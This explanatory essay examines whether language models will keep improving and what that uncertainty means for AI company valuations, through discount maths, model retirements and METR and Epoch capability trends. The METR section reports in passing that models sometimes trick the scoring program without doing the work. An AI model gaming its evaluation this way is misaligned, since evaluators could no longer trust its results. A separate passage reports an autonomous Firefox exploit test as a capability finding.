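# Whether language models will keep improving, and what that uncertainty means for the value of AI companies

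## The two questions and the concepts they need

A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. ChatGPT made the technology famous in November 2022, and investors have since paid very high prices for companies that build the models, make chips for them or rent out the computers that run them. In his August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran puts the combined stock market value of seven big American technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, at $23.7 trillion.

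The price of an AI company depends mostly on profits it has not made yet, many of them ten or more years away. Those profits depend in part on models that nobody has trained yet. This connects the question of whether language models will keep improving to the question of how doubt about that improvement affects the value of the companies. People who argue about these two questions usually fail to distinguish whether capability will grow, how fast it will grow, and who will profit.

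Capability means what a model can do, measured by the tasks it completes, and is separate from how widely people use the model or how much it earns. Whether capability will grow is easier to settle than whether use or earnings will, but the answer is also less useful to an investor, because one new model slightly better than the last would count as growth.

The speed of improvement matters more, because AI companies have signed contracts that commit them to payments by fixed dates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026, has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers of computing power. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes from the company's prospectus that its annual revenue must also reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. If models become good enough to earn that much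 only in 2036, they will do little to help a company pay bills due in 2030.

Predicting AI's technical progress correctly may not be enough to predict which companies will profit from it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose only 45% in the third, even though AI was still improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to rivals, since users disliked several Claude releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, adds a shortage of computing capacity and the move of some business customers to cheaper open models.

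### How a model is trained and run

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that govern how each step of the calculation affects the next. Training starts with random parameters. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes given tests. Training on these problems makes the model more likely to reuse whatever approach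 led to a right answer.

Compute is the computing work spent on training or running models. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and two per parameter for each token the finished model processes. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, the first stage of training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A 1,000-token answer would take about 2 × 10¹⁴, so about 30 billion such answers would use as much compute as that first stage.

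The developer pays for training before the model earns anything, and the bill doesn't depend on how many customers later use the model. Running the model is called inference, and its cost grows with the number of requests and the length of each task. An agent is a model that works through many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser. It may use a million tokens on one task, which takes a thousand times the compute of the short answer above.

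A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of work and stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on that index, above the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index is good for ranking models, but a point on it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours of work saved, let alone a fixed number of dollars.

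In December 2026 the strongest models write working software and carry out long jobs as agents with little supervision, and even models some way behind them can do work that recently needed a specialist. For example, software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches every user, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could do this. In a sealed test environment, it worked out flaws in six recent versions of the Firefox browser and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It did so without human input, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. Epoch's researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. Use has also spread in science, and Bogaart and colleagues note that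 biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold.

### What distant profits are worth today

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now can earn a return in the meantime. The present value of a future payment is the amount that would grow to match it if invested today at a given annual return, called the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 due in ten years has a present value of 100 ÷ 1.10¹⁰, or about $39. If the payment is delayed to year fifteen, its present value drops to about $24. This is the simplest reason the speed of progress matters even to an investor who is quite sure that progress will come.

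Choosing a discount rate starts with the return on a safe investment. The yield on ten-year US government debt rose from 4.75% to 5.29% during September 2026 (Damodaran, 2026, *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows*). Discounted at those yields, a safe $100 due in ten years fell in value from about $63 to about $60 within the month, with no news about AI. Investors want a higher return from a risky company than from a government. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* uses a rate of 10% for Anthropic.

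A discounted cash flow valuation applies the same sum to a whole company. The analyst forecasts the cash left over each year after the company has paid its costs and invested in its growth, marks each year's figure down, and adds them up:

Value = CF₁ ÷ (1 + r) + CF₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + CF₃ ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

Here CF is the cash flow expected in a given year and r is the discount rate. Damodaran describes the result as an estimate of intrinsic value, which depends on the size and uncertainty of the expected cash flows. Analysts don't forecast each year indefinitely, so they assume a constant growth rate g after some point, often year ten. The value at that date of all later cash flows is the next year's cash flow divided by (r − g).

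Three hypothetical companies show where a fast-growing company's value comes from. Each produces $1 billion of cash in its first year, and the discount rate is 10%. Cash flow grows at the stated rate up to year ten and at 3% a year after that.

| Growth up to year ten | Value from years 1–5 | Value from years 6–10 | Value from later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $4.0bn (28%) | $2.9bn (20%) | $7.4bn (52%) | $14.3bn |
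| 20% a year | $5.5bn (13%) | $8.4bn (20%) | $29.3bn (68%) | $43.1bn |
| 40% a year | $7.8bn (5%) | $26.0bn (17%) | $117.2bn (78%) | $151bn |

The fastest-growing company costs $151 billion, and its first five years account for about a twentieth of that price. If the company loses money in those years, as young AI companies tend to, the later years have to cover those losses as well as the whole price.

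Some finance scholars think the exercise is hopeless for companies like these. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, jokes that the gap between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation probably comes down to whether the perpetual growth rate is 3% or 3.5%. That overstates the effect, since moving from 3% to 3.5% in the bottom row of the table adds about 6% to the value. But the table supports Phalippou's serious point that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. Cutting growth in the first decade from 40% to 20% removes more than two thirds of the value. First-decade growth is also the input that the future of language models affects most directly, and Phalippou doubts that anyone can say what the AI industry will look like in even five years.

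### Revenue, margins and multiples

Cash flows far in the future are hard to forecast, so people who discuss AI companies mostly rely on current figures. Operating profit is revenue minus the cost of running the business, before interest and tax, and the operating margin is that profit as a share of revenue. Mowshowitz, relaying a Bloomberg report, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. "Adjusted" means the company has left some costs out.

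Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's third quarter gives a run rate of about $67 billion, but the company's revenue over the first nine months of 2026 was only about $33 billion. Both figures are correct, and figures for the whole industry differ in the same way. Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, an interview with the analyst Azeem Azhar, puts AI revenue at $110 billion over the past twelve months and at $175 billion with June 2026 annualised. A run rate describes a fast-growing business better than last year's total does, as long as the month or quarter used was typical and customers stay.

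Market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Divide it by a year's revenue and the result is the price-to-revenue multiple. In June 2026, when Anthropic was still private and carried a valuation of $965 billion, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* worked out a multiple of about 22, using projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion times four. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

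The economist Baker (2026), in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, objects that such a multiple of revenue ignores costs. Baker imagines a company that takes in $300 billion a year and spends all of it. The company makes no profit, but a multiple of five would still value it at $1.5 trillion. The objection is sound, though defenders of multiples would answer that a high multiple reflects high margins expected in the future. But the same multiple of revenue can correspond to very different multiples of profit. On the June projections, Anthropic's operating margin was about 5%, so 22 times revenue was about 430 times operating profit. With a 30% margin on the same sales, it would have been 74 times operating profit.

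### Four kinds of company

"AI company" covers businesses that earn money in different ways. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell the processors. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon buy them for their data centres and rent out the compute. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent that compute to train models, then sell access to the models. Other companies buy that access and use it to build finished products, such as tools for lawyers or programmers. Some firms do several of these things. Google, for example, develops models, runs a cloud business and has its own AI chips, which Broadcom produces.

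In the AI supply chain, one company's costs are another's revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. The big cloud providers have also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic while selling them compute, and model developers can in turn invest in firms that build on their models (Fortune, 2026). Some of the demand for AI therefore comes from customers spending money that the seller invested in them.

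Accounting rules put these costs and revenues in different years. Suppose a cloud provider buys $40 billion of chips and expects them to last five years. The chip maker books $40 billion of revenue now. The cloud provider pays the cash now but deducts only $8 billion a year from its profit. Damodaran (2026) argues in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* that this timing has raised the total reported earnings of US companies during the building boom, and that the interests of the different groups are starting to diverge.

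The price of compute affects AI developers and their suppliers differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, so the expense equaled 55% of revenue. Had compute been a fifth cheaper, Anthropic would have saved about $1.8 billion, and its suppliers would have lost the same amount unless Anthropic had bought more at the lower price.

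A better model can be good news for its developer and bad news for a software firm whose product it might replace. *The AI Whateverpocalypse Trade* (Levine, February 2026) describes a mock business plan in which someone launches an AI tool for a trade such as tax planning, goes on financial television, and waits to be asked whether the tool will put financial advisers out of business. Damodaran observed that investors were marking down software companies at about that time. Investors also reacted badly to new AI spending at Meta and Amazon. They seem to have feared both that AI would work well enough to ruin the software firms and that it would not earn back what the big spenders had invested. Those fears are compatible if the gains from AI go to other companies or to customers.

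Spending cuts would again affect the groups differently. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI infrastructure providers to announce a cut within six months. A chip maker would lose revenue as soon as orders fell. The cloud provider's cash flow would improve at once, but its reported profit would barely change at first because it would still be writing off chips bought in earlier years.

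## The claim that today's models are the weakest there will be

The case for AI companies often starts from the saying that the AI you are using today is the worst you will ever use. This can be read as close to a truism or as a bold forecast. People move from the first reading to the second without noticing, although the truism is of very little use to an investor.

### Where the saying comes from

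The claim's best-known source is Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies innovation and wrote *Co-Intelligence* (April 2024). In the book, Mollick tells readers that whatever AI they use now will turn out to be "the worst AI you will ever use", a sentence quoted in the writer Derek Sivers's reading notes, *Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick*. Mollick offered it as working advice. It is the last of four rules that Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford programme for entrepreneurs in Africa and Asia, published alongside a podcast interview with him, and there it begins with "Assume". In the interview, Mollick complained about startups that build their products around the problems of present models, and said that we don't know how good AI is going to get. The host was less careful and told listeners that today's AI would be "nothing compared to what's coming".

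The rule doesn't depend on Mollick's own forecast. The book sketches four futures for AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, Mollick thinks AI is unlikely to stay where it is and will most likely grow either linearly or exponentially.

OpenAI's executives went further. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told students in spring 2024 that GPT-4 was the dumbest model they would ever "have to use again by a lot". In the same talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he predicted that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4 and that GPT-6 could be a lot smarter than GPT-5. Kevin Weil, then the company's product chief, told listeners in Lenny's Podcast's *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025) that today's model is the worst they will use "for the rest of your life". He advised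 product builders to aim for abilities that models are only beginning to show. The reasoning given in the episode was that new models were arriving every three to four months, rather than every six to nine as before, and that costs were falling by orders of magnitude.

These statements contain three different claims:

- **The floor claim.** The best model available at any later date will be at least as capable as the best one today. If F(t) is the capability of the frontier at time t, then F(t) ≥ F(0) for every later t.
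- **The improvement claim.** The next frontier models will be noticeably better than the present ones, and the ones after that better again.
- **The user claim.** The model that a particular person has will never get worse.

The improvement claim implies the floor claim, but the floor claim would be true even if nobody ever trained a better model. The user claim is about access, so it can be false when the other two are true, as when a developer withdraws someone's favourite model while the best models keep improving. It could also be true for years after the best models stopped improving, as people with old or free models caught up.

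Writing F(t) as one number hides the fact that a new model can be better at programming and worse at conversation. The floor claim is safest when old models stay available, because users can then pick whichever model is better for their task.

### Why the frontier should not fall

The first premise of the argument for a floor is that developers can keep what they have trained. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The file doesn't wear out, and a copy works as well as the original.

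Developers also have no need to replace a model with a worse one, because they can keep selling the old model when a training run disappoints. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) gives one clear example of a disappointing run and one possible one, neither of which made the best available models worse. GPT-4.5 did only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and OpenAI wrote that it was not a frontier model. Anthropic had said it would probably release a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus in late 2024, but it still hadn't by March 2025, and Carlini wondered whether the model was not that impressive.

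The remaining premise concerns cost, because a saved model is no use to anyone who can't afford to run it. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is an eightfold fall over two years. A newer, smaller model may be the one that reaches that level, so the estimate supports treating today's performance as a floor even if nobody runs today's models again.

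Prices don't necessarily fall when costs do, though. The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that a shortage of compute was causing outages across the industry and forcing providers to charge more for compute-intensive tools. If demand for answers grows faster than the supply of chips, each answer can cost the customer more even if it takes less compute.

Even if a developer went bankrupt, the argument would not obviously fail. The money spent on training would already be gone, so whoever bought the weights (the model's trained parameters) would have a reason to keep the model running as long as customers paid more than it cost to run.

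The premises establish that the frontier need not fall, but the floor claim is that it will not. For that to be true, someone who holds the weights must also want to offer the model and be free to do so. Thousands of people may hold the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model's weights are usually held by one company and its cloud partners, and companies have often given their users less than before.

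### Cases where users got less

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and several other models from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI gave no notice. The older models disappeared from each account once it had GPT-5, and old GPT-4o conversations opened in the new model. Many users were angry. One whom Willison quotes had relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt the work. Sam Altman gave in the next day, and by 12 August paying customers had GPT-4o back. Free users did not, and Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* compared the episode to a dealer's free sample because the model was now behind a $20-a-month paywall.

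OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had a warmer personality in response to the complaints. The 0.1% is a weak measure of how many people preferred the old model, since free users couldn't choose it. Even so, 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that Willison reported in August 2025 would be 700,000 people. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) kept most of these models for longer, though VentureBeat reported that API access to a version of GPT-4o would also end that February.

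The user claim is therefore false. The floor claim mostly holds, because GPT-5 was stronger at reasoning and programming, and OpenAI could restore the old model at any time, as it later did. It is less clear whether the floor claim holds for conversational warmth. Some people lost the best model they knew of for their purposes, but there is no agreed test of whether it was the best, and Willison admitted he had no idea how to test for emotional nuance.

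Mollick, the best-known advocate of the saying, had a different complaint about the launch. "GPT-5" referred to several models of very different strength, and ChatGPT selected which one would answer. In a post that Willison reproduced, Mollick wrote that people would "sometimes get one of the worst AIs available" unless they paid and knew which setting to choose, and that the model might even change within a conversation. An answer could therefore easily come from a weaker model than the one before it.

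A model can also get worse for its users while its weights stay the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in Anthropic's systems that degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on one group of servers corrupted some of the text that Sonnet 4 and two larger models produced. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations for a particular chip, affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, which gives such faults more places to arise. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

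Quality declined again in spring 2026, this time partly because of a deliberate choice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its programming tool to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the tool look frozen. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April it told the model to keep its text short, and one set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance. The company had reversed all three changes by 20 April. Customers noticed the problems before Anthropic's own tests could reproduce them.

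Developers sometimes remove an ability on purpose. The Chinese company Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. To leave users with less of an ability than they had before, a developer would have to remove more of it than the new model had gained and also withdraw the old model. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model, because people keep their copies.

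A model can be too expensive for most people to use. When OpenAI brought back its older models in August 2025, it offered GPT-4.5 only on its most expensive individual plan, and Altman explained that it "costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run the models). Governments can restrict access too. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The best models were as capable as before, but Italians who obeyed the block had less available to them than a month earlier. If the largest economies all banned the most capable models at once, the claim that today's models are the weakest there will be could fail for every lawful user, even though the banned models still existed. That seems to be the most realistic way for the claim to fail, and it would take far more political agreement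 than governments have shown so far.

### What the claim leaves open

Suppose, then, that the floor holds. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, puts the best public models at up to 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

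H(t) = 27 × 2^(t/d) hours.

The table applies this to three possible paths for model capability over the coming years. The fastest uses METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, and the middle one assumes seven months. On the flat path, new models stop being much better than old ones.

| Capability path | After one year | In 40-hour weeks | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 27 hours | less than one | 27 hours |
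| Doubling every 7 months | about 89 hours | just over two | about 290 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | about 270 hours | nearly seven | about 2,700 hours |

All three paths satisfy the floor claim. A year from now, a developer on the flat path would still be selling help with jobs that take three or four days. It could grow by finding more customers for such jobs and save money by training fewer large models, but every rival that reached 27 hours would be selling much the same thing. On the fastest path, the developer could offer to take on a project that would occupy a skilled person for most of two months. The middle path reaches roughly that point a year later, a long delay for a company that has promised its suppliers payments on fixed dates.

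A tenfold longer horizon wouldn't necessarily bring ten times the revenue. The model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so a customer who wants dependable work will give it shorter ones. But horizons of 27 and 270 hours are so different that the same valuation is unlikely to suit both.

In March 2025, Carlini described a similar range of outcomes. Within three to five years, language models might outdo human experts at most economically useful mental work, or the best models might improve only in "normal" ways, becoming cheaper and somewhat more capable without causing upheaval. Carlini expected something in between but would not have been surprised by either. Someone can believe that today's AI is the worst they will ever use without having a view on which of these outcomes is coming.

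### Airliners and the point of "good enough"

A talk about passenger aircraft by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gives Raffel a reason to take the flat path seriously even without a technical obstacle. Before Boeing began developing the 747 in the mid-1960s, airliners had been getting faster and larger for years, and people expected this to continue. Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its planned supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, most large airliners still resemble the 747. Engineers could build faster ones, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

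Raffel suspects that language models may go the same way, and cites another Epoch estimate that the cost of training a frontier model rises about fivefold each year. At that rate, a $10 billion bill becomes $250 billion in two years, so the improvement has to be worth increasingly more to justify the cost. Meanwhile, today's models may already be capable enough for many tasks. Writing a taco recipe, for example, doesn't require a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. When Willison asked Claude Fable to fix a small fault in a web page, the model built an elaborate system for running the page and taking screenshots before it changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done that job better, and suggests that developers focus on shrinking models that are already good enough.

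The history of airliners is even less encouraging than Raffel suggests. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and since it retired, the fastest scheduled flight across the Atlantic has been slower than it was in 1976. Carlini gives a similar example, the Moon, where twelve people walked between 1969 and 1972 and nobody had returned by 2025. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, then halved within five more. Aircraft and rockets need constant spending on parts, fuel and skilled crews, and the ability to fly them is lost when the spending stops. A stored model is much cheaper to preserve, so language models are less likely than airliners to fall below the level they have already reached. The economic argument against pushing performance higher applies to both.

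The usual reply to Raffel is that intelligence, unlike speed, has no natural point at which it is enough. If a flight takes seven hours, doubling the speed saves three and a half hours, and each further doubling saves half as much as the one before, so the total saving can never exceed seven hours. Doubling a model's time horizon adds jobs that the model couldn't do at all, and some of the longest jobs, such as developing a drug, are among the most valuable. Better models may also help to build their successors, whereas a faster airliner does little to help engineers design the next one.

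Carlini adds that no known physical law limits what a language model can do. This is true, but no physical law stopped supersonic passenger flight either. The point doesn't answer Raffel, because the airliner comparison is about what customers will pay for.

The evidence from Claude Code on that question is mixed. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting because users said they would rather have more intelligence by default and choose less for simple tasks. But while medium was the default, most users kept it, even after Anthropic added notices that they could change it. They may not have read the notices, or medium may have been good enough. They were also mostly programmers, who have more use for a stronger model than most people do. Altman told the Stanford students that it made no difference whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, so long as it created more value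 than that. Yet even he could imagine models with the intelligence of a PhD in every field and no detectable change in world economic growth for years afterwards.

Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. There is probably a point at which models are good enough for recipes, routine letters and small repairs to web pages, and cheap models may already have reached it. There is no sign of such a point for scientific research and large engineering projects. Whether the frontier developers end up like the builders of supersonic airliners depends on how much of their revenue comes from the harder work, and on whether that revenue can grow as fast as the cost of training.

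## What the measured trends show

The doubling times behind the capability paths above came from METR, whose time-horizon chart is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the argument that AI will be a big deal. People often post it to suggest that models will soon replace much of the world's office work, but whether it supports that depends on what METR measures.

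### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

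METR then gives a model the tools to work on a computer and runs it six times on each task. Human reviewers check suspicious runs, because models sometimes trick the scoring program without doing the work. METR now has a success rate for every task, and it fits a logistic curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half for any value of b.

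Take a hypothetical model with a horizon of one hour and b equal to 1. Each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success:

| Human time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models the gap can be wider. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a difference of more than five times. Those figures imply a b of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, since measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR does find that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

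The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Their success rates also vary among tasks at the horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who learned which jobs the model always gets right could rely on it for those.

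METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, so exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. In figures METR published in January 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold rise, or 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, or 151 days per doubling. METR's line also includes the models in between and gives a doubling time of 131 days.

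### The estimates so far

If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year, so small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in yearly growth.

| METR's estimate | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 170 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 228 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
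| January 2026 | since 2024 | 228 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent public models | newer, harder set | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Part of the apparent speedup from threefold to tenfold a year comes from a change in METR's tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones, although the two calculations covered mostly the same models. The new tasks made the trend steeper, lowering the scores of the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

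There is still good evidence that progress accelerated, because the doubling time also shortens when the tasks stay the same. On the old task set, it was 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The last figure is almost exactly the 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate. Progress seems to have become faster around 2024 and then continued at roughly that rate, although METR's 95% range for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, equivalent to growth of about five to eleven times a year.

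*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, gives a horizon of 27 hours. That is about five times Opus 4.5's horizon a year earlier, whereas a 3.6-month doubling time implies tenfold growth. The two horizons were measured on different tasks, so the shortfall isn't evidence of a slowdown. GPT-5's revision shows how much a model's horizon can change when the tasks change, so growth rates calculated from different editions of the chart can be misleading.

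### How well the trend survives checking

One obvious weakness is that METR treats the time a person needs for each task as an exact number, even when it rests on one or two people or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redoes the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

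Most of this contrast follows from the mathematics. If every human time is off by the same factor, every model's horizon is off by that factor too, so the whole line shifts up or down without changing slope. An error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction would mean that the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But at the latest doubling time, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so that error would make a ten-year forecast only about four months early or late.

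The reanalysis could not test for an error that grows with the length of the task. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, they would finish faster, and the long tasks would look shorter than they should. Suppose a model's measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the later horizon should have been 16 hours. That would be four doublings, or one every three months, so METR's trend line would be too flat. If less skilled people did the harder tasks, the line would be too steep.

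ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether the skill of the people it timed varies with task length. There is some reason to think this matters, because METR acknowledges that the people it timed on software tasks had more experience than those it timed on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. If the mix of these fields changes with task length, the skill of the people changes too.

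Another difficulty is that a task that takes a human ten times as long may not be ten times as hard for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks of roughly 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

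This suggests that some of the growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, required little improvement in the models. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth after models had passed it. In METR's January figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 113 days, close to the latest estimate, though the figure is rough because it is based on only two models.

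None of these checks can rule out a plateau. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no sign of slowing. But a curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first. METR doesn't fit such a curve, because tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different estimates of where the ceiling is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

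METR's tasks are mostly about computing. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, covers more ground. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because few models have taken every test and a 70% on an easy test means less than a 70% on a hard one. The index uses an idea from school examinations, where statisticians estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time. In simplified form,

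expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests together.

For example, suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has a difficulty of 165, and both have an s of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. A model at 170 should score about 95% and 62%. A third model at 190 should score only about four points higher than the second on the easy benchmark, so nearly all the information about it must come from harder benchmarks.

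Until November 2026, Epoch reported a best estimate for each model with a range around it. It now uses a Bayesian method, which works out how plausible every possible set of capabilities is, given the models' benchmark scores. Barry (2026) presents this in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a way to justify uncertainty estimates better and to compare models directly. In an example from Bogaart and colleagues, OpenAI's Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. For models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved ECI scores by only about one point on average.

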